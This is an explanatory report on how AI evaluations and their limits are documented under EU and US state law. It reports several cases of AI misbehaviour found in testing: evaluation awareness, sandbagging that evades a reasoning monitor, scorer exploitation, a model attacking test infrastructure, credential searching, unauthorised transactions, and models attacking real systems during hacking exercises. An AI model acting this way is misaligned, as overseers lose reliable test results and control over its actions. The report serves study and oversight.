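**Sorting errors by type** can expose a weakness that an average hides. OpenAI put Astra in simulated workplaces, with email, browsers and sales software, and gave it ambiguous instructions that could lead it to do harm by accident. Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of cases overall, but the rate was 0% for destructive actions and 6.8% for unauthorised transactions. OpenAI then gave the model a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, which users get by default. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%, while the rate of data leaks went from 4.3% to 4.5%. The overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, which doesn't show that the policy reduced unauthorised transactions but not data leaks.

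One type of error can also become more common while the total falls. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. The monitor raised a minor flag on 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra, but it raised more flags on Astra for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

A developer should choose its task categories before it sees the results and report the number of tasks in each. If it divides 200 tasks in enough different ways, it will find a category where the model happens to score poorly by chance.

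**Changing the conditions** shows how far a finding depends on the set-up. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes in its card, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. The internet and all the targets were simulated. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A developer that used only the more explicit instructions would have reported a rate thirty times lower. Developers should report both rates and say which instructions are closer to what customers write.

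### Why a result may mislead

Faults in an evaluation can make a model look less capable, more capable or better behaved than it is. The table shows which way each fault usually skews the results and gives a check that can reveal the fault.

| Limitation of the evaluation | Usual effect | Check | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little elicitation | The model looks less capable | Keep improving the prompts and tools, and see whether the score still rises | The effort spent, the gain from the last round and the methods not tried |
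| The model recognises the test | The model looks better behaved | Search its written reasoning for remarks about testing, and compare runs with and without them | The rate, the result in each group and how the developer measured it |
| The model underperforms on purpose | The model looks less capable | Fine-tune it on similar tasks, and compare its scores on related tests | Any unexplained drop, and how well the check works on known cases |
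| The model exploits the scorer | The model looks more capable | Read the successful transcripts, and rerun the tasks with the shortcut closed | The number of cases and the score under each way of counting them |
| Safeguards hide a capability | The model looks less capable | Count refusals, and test a version without safeguards | The raw score, the refusals and the score without safeguards |
| The settings differ from real use | Either direction | Test the environment itself before and during the runs | The differences, their probable effect and how the developer checked the settings |

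### Matching attackers and customers

Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, to reduce the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them. The provider can adjust the computing power, tools and prompts, or fine-tune the model. It must at least match the elicitation skill of the people likely to misuse the model. The elicitation must also match the model's expected use, including the tools and software the provider plans or is considering for it. If customers already use similar models with other tools, the provider must test with equivalents of those too, unless it can rule out that use.

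The Code does not set a general skill level for misusers, because the level depends on the danger. For protecting models from theft, however, Zacherl's copy defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If the provider of the hacking model expected misusers like these, its own elicitation would look limited. Two engineers working for three weeks put in six person-weeks, while ten people working for three months put in about 130. Attackers would spend only part of that time on prompts and tools, but the provider should explain why its effort was enough.

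The best evidence would be a record of how the score changed as the engineers worked. Suppose it was 48% after the first week, 59% after the second and 62% after the third. The gains are getting smaller, so the engineers may be close to the limit of their methods. A different method, such as fine-tuning, could still raise the score further.

Developers often give much less detail. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared developers' reports with Appendix 3.2, noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentioned special training, scaffolding (the software around a model) and prompting "where relevant", without specifying which tests received which. In the Astra card, OpenAI again introduces its dangerous-capability tests by saying that it used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant". Readers cannot tell from that phrase how much work preceded a low score on a particular test.

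### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular problem for tests of behaviour, because a model may act more carefully when it recognises one. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025) reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

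System cards from 2026 describe evaluation awareness in released models. Apollo Research tested Astra before release, and OpenAI reports that the model mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Anthropic describes the rates in its Claude Mythos 5 card as "significant, and not always verbalized", and reports significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

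These rates depend heavily on the test, so readers should not use them to rank models from different companies. When OpenAI reran its staff's coding tasks, which were closer to real work than Apollo's tests, Astra showed awareness in only 9.6% of cases. That was still higher than Sol's 2.8% and the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models.

A high rate of awareness does not prove that awareness changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task on which either model had shown signs of awareness in its reasoning. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Awareness expressed in the models' reasoning therefore does not seem to explain Astra's better result, though the check cannot rule out an effect from awareness they did not express. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour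 it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because rates of awareness were high and Apollo had only three days for testing.

Anthropic tried to test directly how evaluation awareness affects Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity that represents this awareness, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, which suggests that the normal tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is. However, the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same in real use, and the normal tests would be a fair guide. A report should state that the tests may overstate the model's safety and explain this doubt.

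Developers also need to say which measure they used, because measures can conflict. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes a card in which Anthropic found more verbalised awareness than in other recent models, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated less. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

A model can distort a capability test by deliberately underperforming, which is called **sandbagging**. To see whether it could detect this, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can sandbag but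 not that it is inclined to. Still, a monitor that misses most known cases offers little assurance that a low score is genuine, so a provider that relies on a monitor should report how often it misses known cases.

### Shortcuts to a high score

METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a score can depend on whether cheating counts as success. The effect is often much smaller. In a correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that a better detection method had found three more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Anthropic marked all three as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

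When several agents worked on the test together, the new method found 11 unintended solutions. This time Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again. The model solved 8 of the 11 without the leaks, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. A rerun takes more work, but it is fairer, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task properly.

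A scorer can also reward the wrong thing even when the model has not cheated. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, tends to give long answers higher scores because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 writes longer answers, so its score falls further, from 57.2 to 51.8. OpenAI publishes both scores and the average lengths, so a reader who disagrees with the deduction can calculate a different one.

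### Safeguards that hide a capability, and safeguards that fail

A refusal can look like a lack of ability. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create a biological threat. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 80%, the score of a consensus of experts. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability could lie anywhere between the two scores, and OpenAI used the higher one as a precaution. Testing a version of the model without refusal training would narrow the range.

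Once a provider knows that the model has a dangerous ability, its case for release depends on the safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test the safeguards, including under attack, and to do so more thoroughly the more its decision relies on them. The provider must consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got round them and how likely their effectiveness is to change. In the hacking test, the customers' version refused 171 of the 200 tasks. That is a good result for direct requests, but it doesn't show how the safeguards would hold up against someone who spends a week on jailbreaks, so the provider needs a separate test with skilled attackers.

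The result of a test of resistance to attacks depends on how many attempts the attackers get. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how well Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. A report that gave only the success rate for a single attempt would make either model look safer.

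The attacks should also be unfamiliar to the model, because contamination can make safeguards look stronger than they are. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. Providers should report how much of the test was new to the model, the attackers' skill and time, and the date of the test. The date matters because someone may publish a better jailbreak the following month.

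### A wrongly described test environment

A description of the test settings is useful only if it is correct. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment with it. The models mostly treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

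The earliest incidents happened in April, but neither company noticed them until Anthropic reviewed its tests in late July. If Anthropic had documented those tests in May, it would have written "no internet access" in good faith, and the entry would have been false.

The mistake also makes the results harder to interpret. An open connection can raise a model's score if it finds a solution online, or lower it if the model wastes time on the wrong target. The runs are also ambiguous evidence of how a model behaves, because a model that believes its surroundings are fictional may treat a company differently once it knows the company is real. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that the target was not real, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions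 from three uncontrolled incidents. It regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reading suits the company, although Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short.

Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet before the runs and monitoring the logs during them could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In the file for the invented hacking test, the developer should therefore replace "no internet access" with something like "before each run, we confirmed that the machine could not reach an outside address".

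Anthropic found the problem in six of 141,006 runs because it searched them for signs of internet access. If the five random transcripts that the Code requires had been drawn from all of these runs, there would have been about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one of the six.

### The safety margin

Limitations should affect the provider's decision as well as its report. The safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires must suit the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

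- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, including too little elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- the safeguards, which someone may get round, switch off or subvert.

The Code gives no formula for the size of the margin. The provider of the hacking model left 20 percentage points between its 30% limit and the 50% tier. Given sampling error alone, the true five-attempt figure could be 41%, which would leave nine points to cover better tools, fine-tuning and anything the testers missed.

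Past cases suggest that this is not much. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, for example, nearly tripled with a different harness. The same proportional increase would raise the hacking model's single-attempt score from 15% to 43%. Hacking tasks may respond quite differently from puzzle games, so the provider should check how much its own earlier models' scores rose after release and base its margin on that.

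### How far, and in which direction?

Many limitation statements would fit any model. For example, "evaluations are imperfect and may not reflect real-world performance" is true but gives an official nothing to act on. OpenAI's general caveat in the Astra card is better because it indicates which way the results might be wrong. It describes them as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might raise them. But it does not indicate how large the error might be for any particular test. A score is also not always a lower bound, since leaked answers and faulty scoring can raise it. In the same card, the UK's AI Security Institute notes that one of its estimates of how well Astra does mathematics without written reasoning may be inflated because the model had seen the problems in training.

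OpenAI is more specific about the limitations of a test in which Astra could have cheated by attacking parts of the test's infrastructure. Astra never did so, whereas Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. OpenAI says the test is limited evidence about other situations because it covered only two planted services during unusually difficult tasks. A reader can tell from this what a further test should cover.

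For the hacking model, a useful statement might read: "Our score of 6 out of 40 on the longest tasks is probably too low. Allowing five attempts per task raised it to 10, the overall score was still rising in the third week of elicitation, and we did not fine-tune the model. However, the score may overstate how well the model would attack a defended network, because nobody defended the targets." The provider cannot quantify every error, and if it also does not know whether an error made the score too high or too low, it should say so.

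A provider cannot list limitations that it does not know about, and these may be the most serious ones. Anthropic, for example, could not have listed the open internet connection in April. But Annex XI requires the methodology for identifying limitations, and a provider can always describe where it looked, how thoroughly and what it found. If a new kind of failure occurs in 1% of open-ended sessions, testers who hold 300 such sessions have only about a 5% chance of missing it.

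That calculation applies only to sessions like the testers' own, and an attacker may work differently. The record is still useful if something goes wrong later, because an official can check whether the provider claimed to have looked for that kind of failure. If it did, the official has reason to doubt the rest of its search. Otherwise, the next provider knows to start there.

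## How do the rules differ for high-risk AI systems?

The provider of a general-purpose model has to look for limitations without knowing everything customers will do with the model, whereas the maker of a hiring filter knows roughly whose job applications it will screen. The AI Act regulates products like the hiring filter strictly because of their use and calls them high-risk AI systems. One group is systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The other is products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices, and the AI safety components in them.

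The Act bases the testing of a high-risk system on its intended purpose. If a model solves 62% of 200 hacking tasks, nobody can say whether it is "accurate enough" without knowing what it is for, but a filter for office job applications can be judged on how well it finds suitable applicants.

The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system does the job its maker designed it for, not the statistical measure of the same name. The maker still has to choose how to measure this and what level is enough.

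### What the maker must write down, and for whom

Four provisions in the European Commission's text of the Act matter most for testing. Article 15 sets the requirements for accuracy and robustness, Article 11 requires a technical file, Annex IV lists the file's contents, and Article 13 covers the instructions for the customer. The Act uses "provider" for both the maker of a system and the developer of a model.

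The maker must complete the technical file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The file is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, which are outside organisations that check certain products before sale. Most makers can assess their own compliance, so it may be that no outsider reads the file unless an authority asks for it. If the same corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office usually replaces the national authority. Small and mid-sized companies can give the information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create.

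On testing, Annex IV requires:

- the test procedures, and the main characteristics of the test data;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects, with an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system;
- test logs and all test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign;
- the system's capabilities and limitations, including its expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people;
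- foreseeable unintended outcomes, and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Annex XI, the equivalent list for models, does not require signatures, logs or a justification of the metric. A signature identifies someone an authority can question, and a date shows whether the test came before the decision to sell. Unlike Annex XI, Annex IV does not explicitly mention evaluation criteria, but a maker can hardly leave them out because the file has to show that the level of accuracy is appropriate.

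The instructions for use go to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer. They must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, the maker of a hiring filter might have to disclose that the filter makes more mistakes with applications scanned from paper. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people.

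Robustness means the system keeps working despite errors, faults and inconsistencies. A maker could test this by submitting the same CV in several layouts to see whether the result changes. Article 15 also requires resistance to attacks, so the maker should check whether applicants can pass the filter by hiding instructions to it in white text. If the filter keeps learning after release, the maker must guard against feedback loops. For example, a filter that learns only from the people an employer hired would get no data on how good the rejected applicants were.

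### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any accuracy figure: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them on representative data and setting thresholds. Each is a technical decision that also requires judging which errors matter. They cite an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no" could score about as well on the general population.

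Hiring has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A filter that rejects everyone classifies 900 applicants correctly, so it is 90% accurate, but it finds none of the suitable ones. The table compares this filter with two other invented ones.

| | Rejects everyone | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants passed | 0 | 100 | 300 |
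| Suitable applicants passed | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 90% | 92% | 78% |
| Precision (share of those passed who are suitable) | Undefined | 60% | 30% |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants passed) | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall equally) | 0% | 60% | 45% |
| F2 score (gives more weight to recall) | 0% | 60% | 64% |

The lenient filter has the lowest accuracy of the three, even though it rejects the fewest suitable people. Accuracy counts rejecting a suitable applicant and passing an unsuitable one equally, but a maker that considers one error worse can give it more weight. The strict filter makes 40 errors of each kind, while the lenient one rejects 10 suitable people and passes 210 unsuitable ones. The lenient filter is better if a wrongful rejection is more than about 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary interview.

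Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weight assumes the two harms can be traded against each other, which is controversial when one of them is a patient's death. The stakes in hiring are lower, but the employer buys the filter and pays for the interviews, while the other error harms the applicant who is wrongly rejected. A maker that asks only its customers about the right weight will probably set it too low.

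Most makers will report more than one metric and have to balance them. The strict filter has the higher F1 score and the lenient one has the higher F2 score, so a maker could decide which filter looks better by choosing the formula. It is also hard for an outsider to tell from an F-score how much weight the maker gave each kind of error. Separate figures for precision and recall are easier to question. The Act does not explicitly require them, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that its requirement for separate results by group rests on similar reasoning.

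The test data must resemble the applicants employers will screen with the filter. Suppose that 80 of the 100 suitable applicants are under 50 and 20 are older, and that the lenient filter finds 78 of the younger group but only 12 of the older one. Its recall is 90% overall, 98% for younger applicants and 60% for older ones. With only 20 people in the older group, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 36% to 81%. The maker needs more suitable older applicants in the test, and adding applicants in general would be a slow way to get them.

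Stratified sampling, a common way to build a test set, keeps each group's share the same as in the full data, but it becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of people over 50 and still contain almost no women over 50, so discrimination against them could go unnoticed.

The maker must also decide who counts as suitable. If it defines suitable candidates as those recruiters hired in the past, a filter can score well by repeating the recruiters' prejudices, and more data of the same kind would not reveal this.

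The last choice is the threshold for release. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should do better than the dermatologists, whereas one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not have to. For the hiring filter, suppose recruiters reading the same 1,000 applications would pass 300 people, including 85 of the suitable ones. If the filter is to replace them, 85% recall is a natural minimum. The lenient filter reaches 90%, but the interval extends down to about 82%, so the test does not show that it would do better than the recruiters on new applicants. Its recall for older applicants is also well below the minimum. If recruiters still read every application and the filter only decides the order, a lower figure could be acceptable.

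Comparing the filter with a human also leaves room for disagreement. The maker could use the average recruiter or the best one, and it might require the filter to do better than both, because applicants may find it harder to challenge a program's decision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that a single threshold for all high-risk systems could not work. They are probably right, given the variety of uses, but an authority then has to judge each maker's reasoning separately, which it can do only if the maker has recorded all four choices. The statement "passed 300 of 1,000 applicants, including 78 of 80 suitable people under 50 and 12 of 20 older ones" would help an employer far more than "78% accurate".

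### What the maker needs from the model's provider

A maker may build its filter on another company's general-purpose model. *Annex XII*, in the European Commission's text, lists the minimum information that the model's provider must supply. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the data used for training and testing, where applicable. The list does not mention evaluation results. However, Article 53 still requires the provider to explain the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable makers to comply with the Act. A provider could supply every item in Annex XII and still break Article 53 if it did not disclose a limitation such as frequent errors with long documents.

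Providers that sign the Code of Practice must publish a contact for such questions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code. They must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. This limit covers only information that the maker needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, and providers can protect their trade secrets. A specific question, such as how often the model misses details in CVs longer than five pages, is therefore harder to refuse than a request for "all evaluation data". Providers that have not signed the Code have no 14-day limit.

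*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and strengthened the position of makers. When the high-risk rules start to apply, the maker and the supplier of the model will have to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the maker needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer that offers a model for anyone to download could sign an agreement with every maker that uses it.

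A company can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting an office assistant to screen applicants. The assistant's original provider must then disclose known limitations and "failure modes" and give access for testing where relevant, unless it clearly stated that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. The company should therefore check the provider's terms before it starts.

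Even complete results from the model's provider would not show how accurate the filter is. If half the CVs in a benchmark fit the job, and the model classifies 90% of both the suitable and the unsuitable ones correctly, then 90% of the CVs it accepts are suitable. Among the 1,000 applicants, the same model with the same error rates would pass 90 of the 100 suitable people and 90 of the 900 unsuitable ones. Only half of those it passed would be suitable, because suitable people are rarer among the applicants than in the benchmark.

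The maker's prompt, the software that extracts text from CVs and the cut-off score can also change the result. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers mostly design tests to compare models, not to judge a particular use. A provider's scores can help a maker choose a model, but the maker then has to test the finished filter on applications like those its customers receive, and again whenever the provider changes the model.

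### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The stated reasons are that standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

The amendments move machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

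Products already on the market are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. For example, a maker that lawfully sells a hiring filter before 2 December 2027 can go on selling the same type and model. Replacing the language model inside the filter would probably count as a significant change, although the amendments do not say so. Makers whose suppliers retire old models may therefore lose the exemption fairly soon.

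### The state of the standards

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standards bodies publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether the standard reflects the Act before listing it.

The most relevant standard for this documentation is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, which was still being drafted in January 2026. It is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures but leave the difficult judgements, such as how many suitable applicants a filter may reject, to makers and authorities. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but the researchers were unsure whether anyone was developing them.

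A standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. Although that title calls the standard harmonised, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed it in June as not yet harmonised under the Act, and entry into force alone would not create the presumption. The standard also covers how a company organises its work, so it would not set a recall target for a hiring filter.

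To publish delayed AI standards sooner, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let them skip the final formal vote if the preceding public consultation had a positive outcome. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, so makers may get a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The July amendments also increased the legal difference between standards and codes of practice. They removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, so the Code for general-purpose models can no longer gain the "general validity" that Article 56 originally offered. The amending regulation confirms that following a code does not create a presumption of conformity. In the meantime, makers of high-risk systems can use national guidance. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, explains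 the technical file with examples.

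## What do US states and other countries require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable general-purpose models, which they call frontier models. All three require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and to summarise what their risk assessments found. Unlike Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, none of the three laws lists the metrics, criteria or methods that the summary must describe.

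### Where the laws came from

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a working group, whose report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as a weaker sequel meant to turn those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

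New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act. The governor negotiated amendments before signing the bill in December 2025, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the bill's text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which reuses most of that wording and adds an annual audit.

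For test documentation, the three state laws require the same four summaries in almost the same words, so a developer could write one report for all three states. The laws differ mainly in audits, filings and deadlines. Law firms disagree about how well the laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common template. The second description is more accurate for test documentation.

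### Which developers have to describe their tests

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore need a full evaluation file in the EU, unless its provider successfully contested the presumption, but none of the three state laws would apply to it.

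The laws also have a revenue test. Only a "large frontier developer", meaning one that together with its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to publish anything about risk assessments. A smaller company with an equally capable model must publish a report that gives the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use, but the report does not have to cover testing.

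Companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them are not covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this exclusion for New York.

### What the report must say about tests

The text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include summaries of:

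- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its own framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps the developer took to follow its framework for this model.

A developer can put these summaries in its system card. SB 53 does not define "summary", and it encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice. For the invented hacking test, a developer might write: "Under our framework, we tested whether the model could carry out long cyberattacks on its own. It scored below our threshold. One outside company took part." These sentences arguably cover the first three items. But a reader would not learn how many tasks there were, how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, or that the model solved 15% of the longest tasks with one attempt each and 25% with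 five.

A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer might break this rule if it published only the 15% and claimed that the model could not manage long attacks. A developer worried about liability may therefore find it safer to publish no figure than a selective one.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the summaries must cover. It includes only foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the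 control of its developer or user.

The cyber part of this definition covers attacks that a model carries out largely by itself. It does not seem to cover a model that makes a human hacker much faster while the hacker directs the work, even though results on the same 200 tasks could be evidence of both dangers. A developer that tested only whether its model speeds up human hackers could argue that it had nothing to summarise. The EU Code requires every signatory to define tiers for four risks, including cyber offence.

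### The developer's own framework

The summaries refer to a "frontier AI framework", which a large developer must write, publish and follow. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of the model's parameters and risks from using models inside the company. A reader would look in the framework for an evaluation criterion, such as the 30% limit on the longest hacking tasks. But the law only requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds. It does not set a minimum level or require thresholds to be measurable.

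The developer also decides in its framework when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Suppose a better harness raises the hacking model's score on the longest tasks from 6 to 11 out of 40. If the developer has defined only retraining as a substantial modification, it can release the new harness without publishing the new score.

Developers can change the framework itself, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a developer raise its limit from 30% to 60% on the day it releases a model and explain the change four weeks later. Readers would still learn of the change, and an unconvincing justification could embarrass the company. The EU Code is stricter on timing, since signatories must confirm their Framework at least two weeks before release.

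### Published reports and confidential filings

The transparency report and the framework are public, so researchers, journalists and customers get more information than the EU rules guarantee them. However, developers may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In the EU, a provider cannot redact its Model Report to protect trade secrets, but the public may never see that report.

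California does not routinely receive a fuller version. SB 53 has no counterpart to the AI Office's right to request the evaluation file, although the state's Attorney General can sue over a violation and may have other means of getting documents. The main confidential filing is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from **internal use**, meaning the developer's own use of its models, for instance to write code or do research. Large developers must send this summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. It can cover unreleased models, which do not require a transparency report.

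New York's version, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from California's in a few ways that affect documentation. The framework must describe the developer's approach "in detail". A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs agreement from the responsible office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can also make further rules on reporting and publication. Without passing another law, New York could therefore require more information about tests, perhaps including the number of tasks and attempts behind each published score.

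In New York and Illinois, large developers must also file a disclosure statement covering ownership, addresses and contacts. The statutes do not require the statement to mention tests. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes such statements as a feature of all three laws, but SB 53 does not require one.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
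|---|---|---|---|
| Who must describe risk assessments | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenues over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| What they must say | Summaries of assessments, results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps under the framework | The same | The same, in a machine-readable format |
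| Published | Framework and transparency report | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Filed with the state | Summaries of internal-use assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Annual compliance audit |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
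| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that publishes no report would break the law without risking this fine.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety.

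The audit under Illinois SB 315 covers compliance with the section of the Act on the framework and the transparency report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly presents this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the law does not require the auditor to check whether a test was any good. For the hacking test, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran the 200 tasks it promised in its framework, compared the score with its 30% limit and published a summary. The auditor would not have to rerun any tasks, or consider whether the 30% limit was too high or three weeks of elicitation too short.

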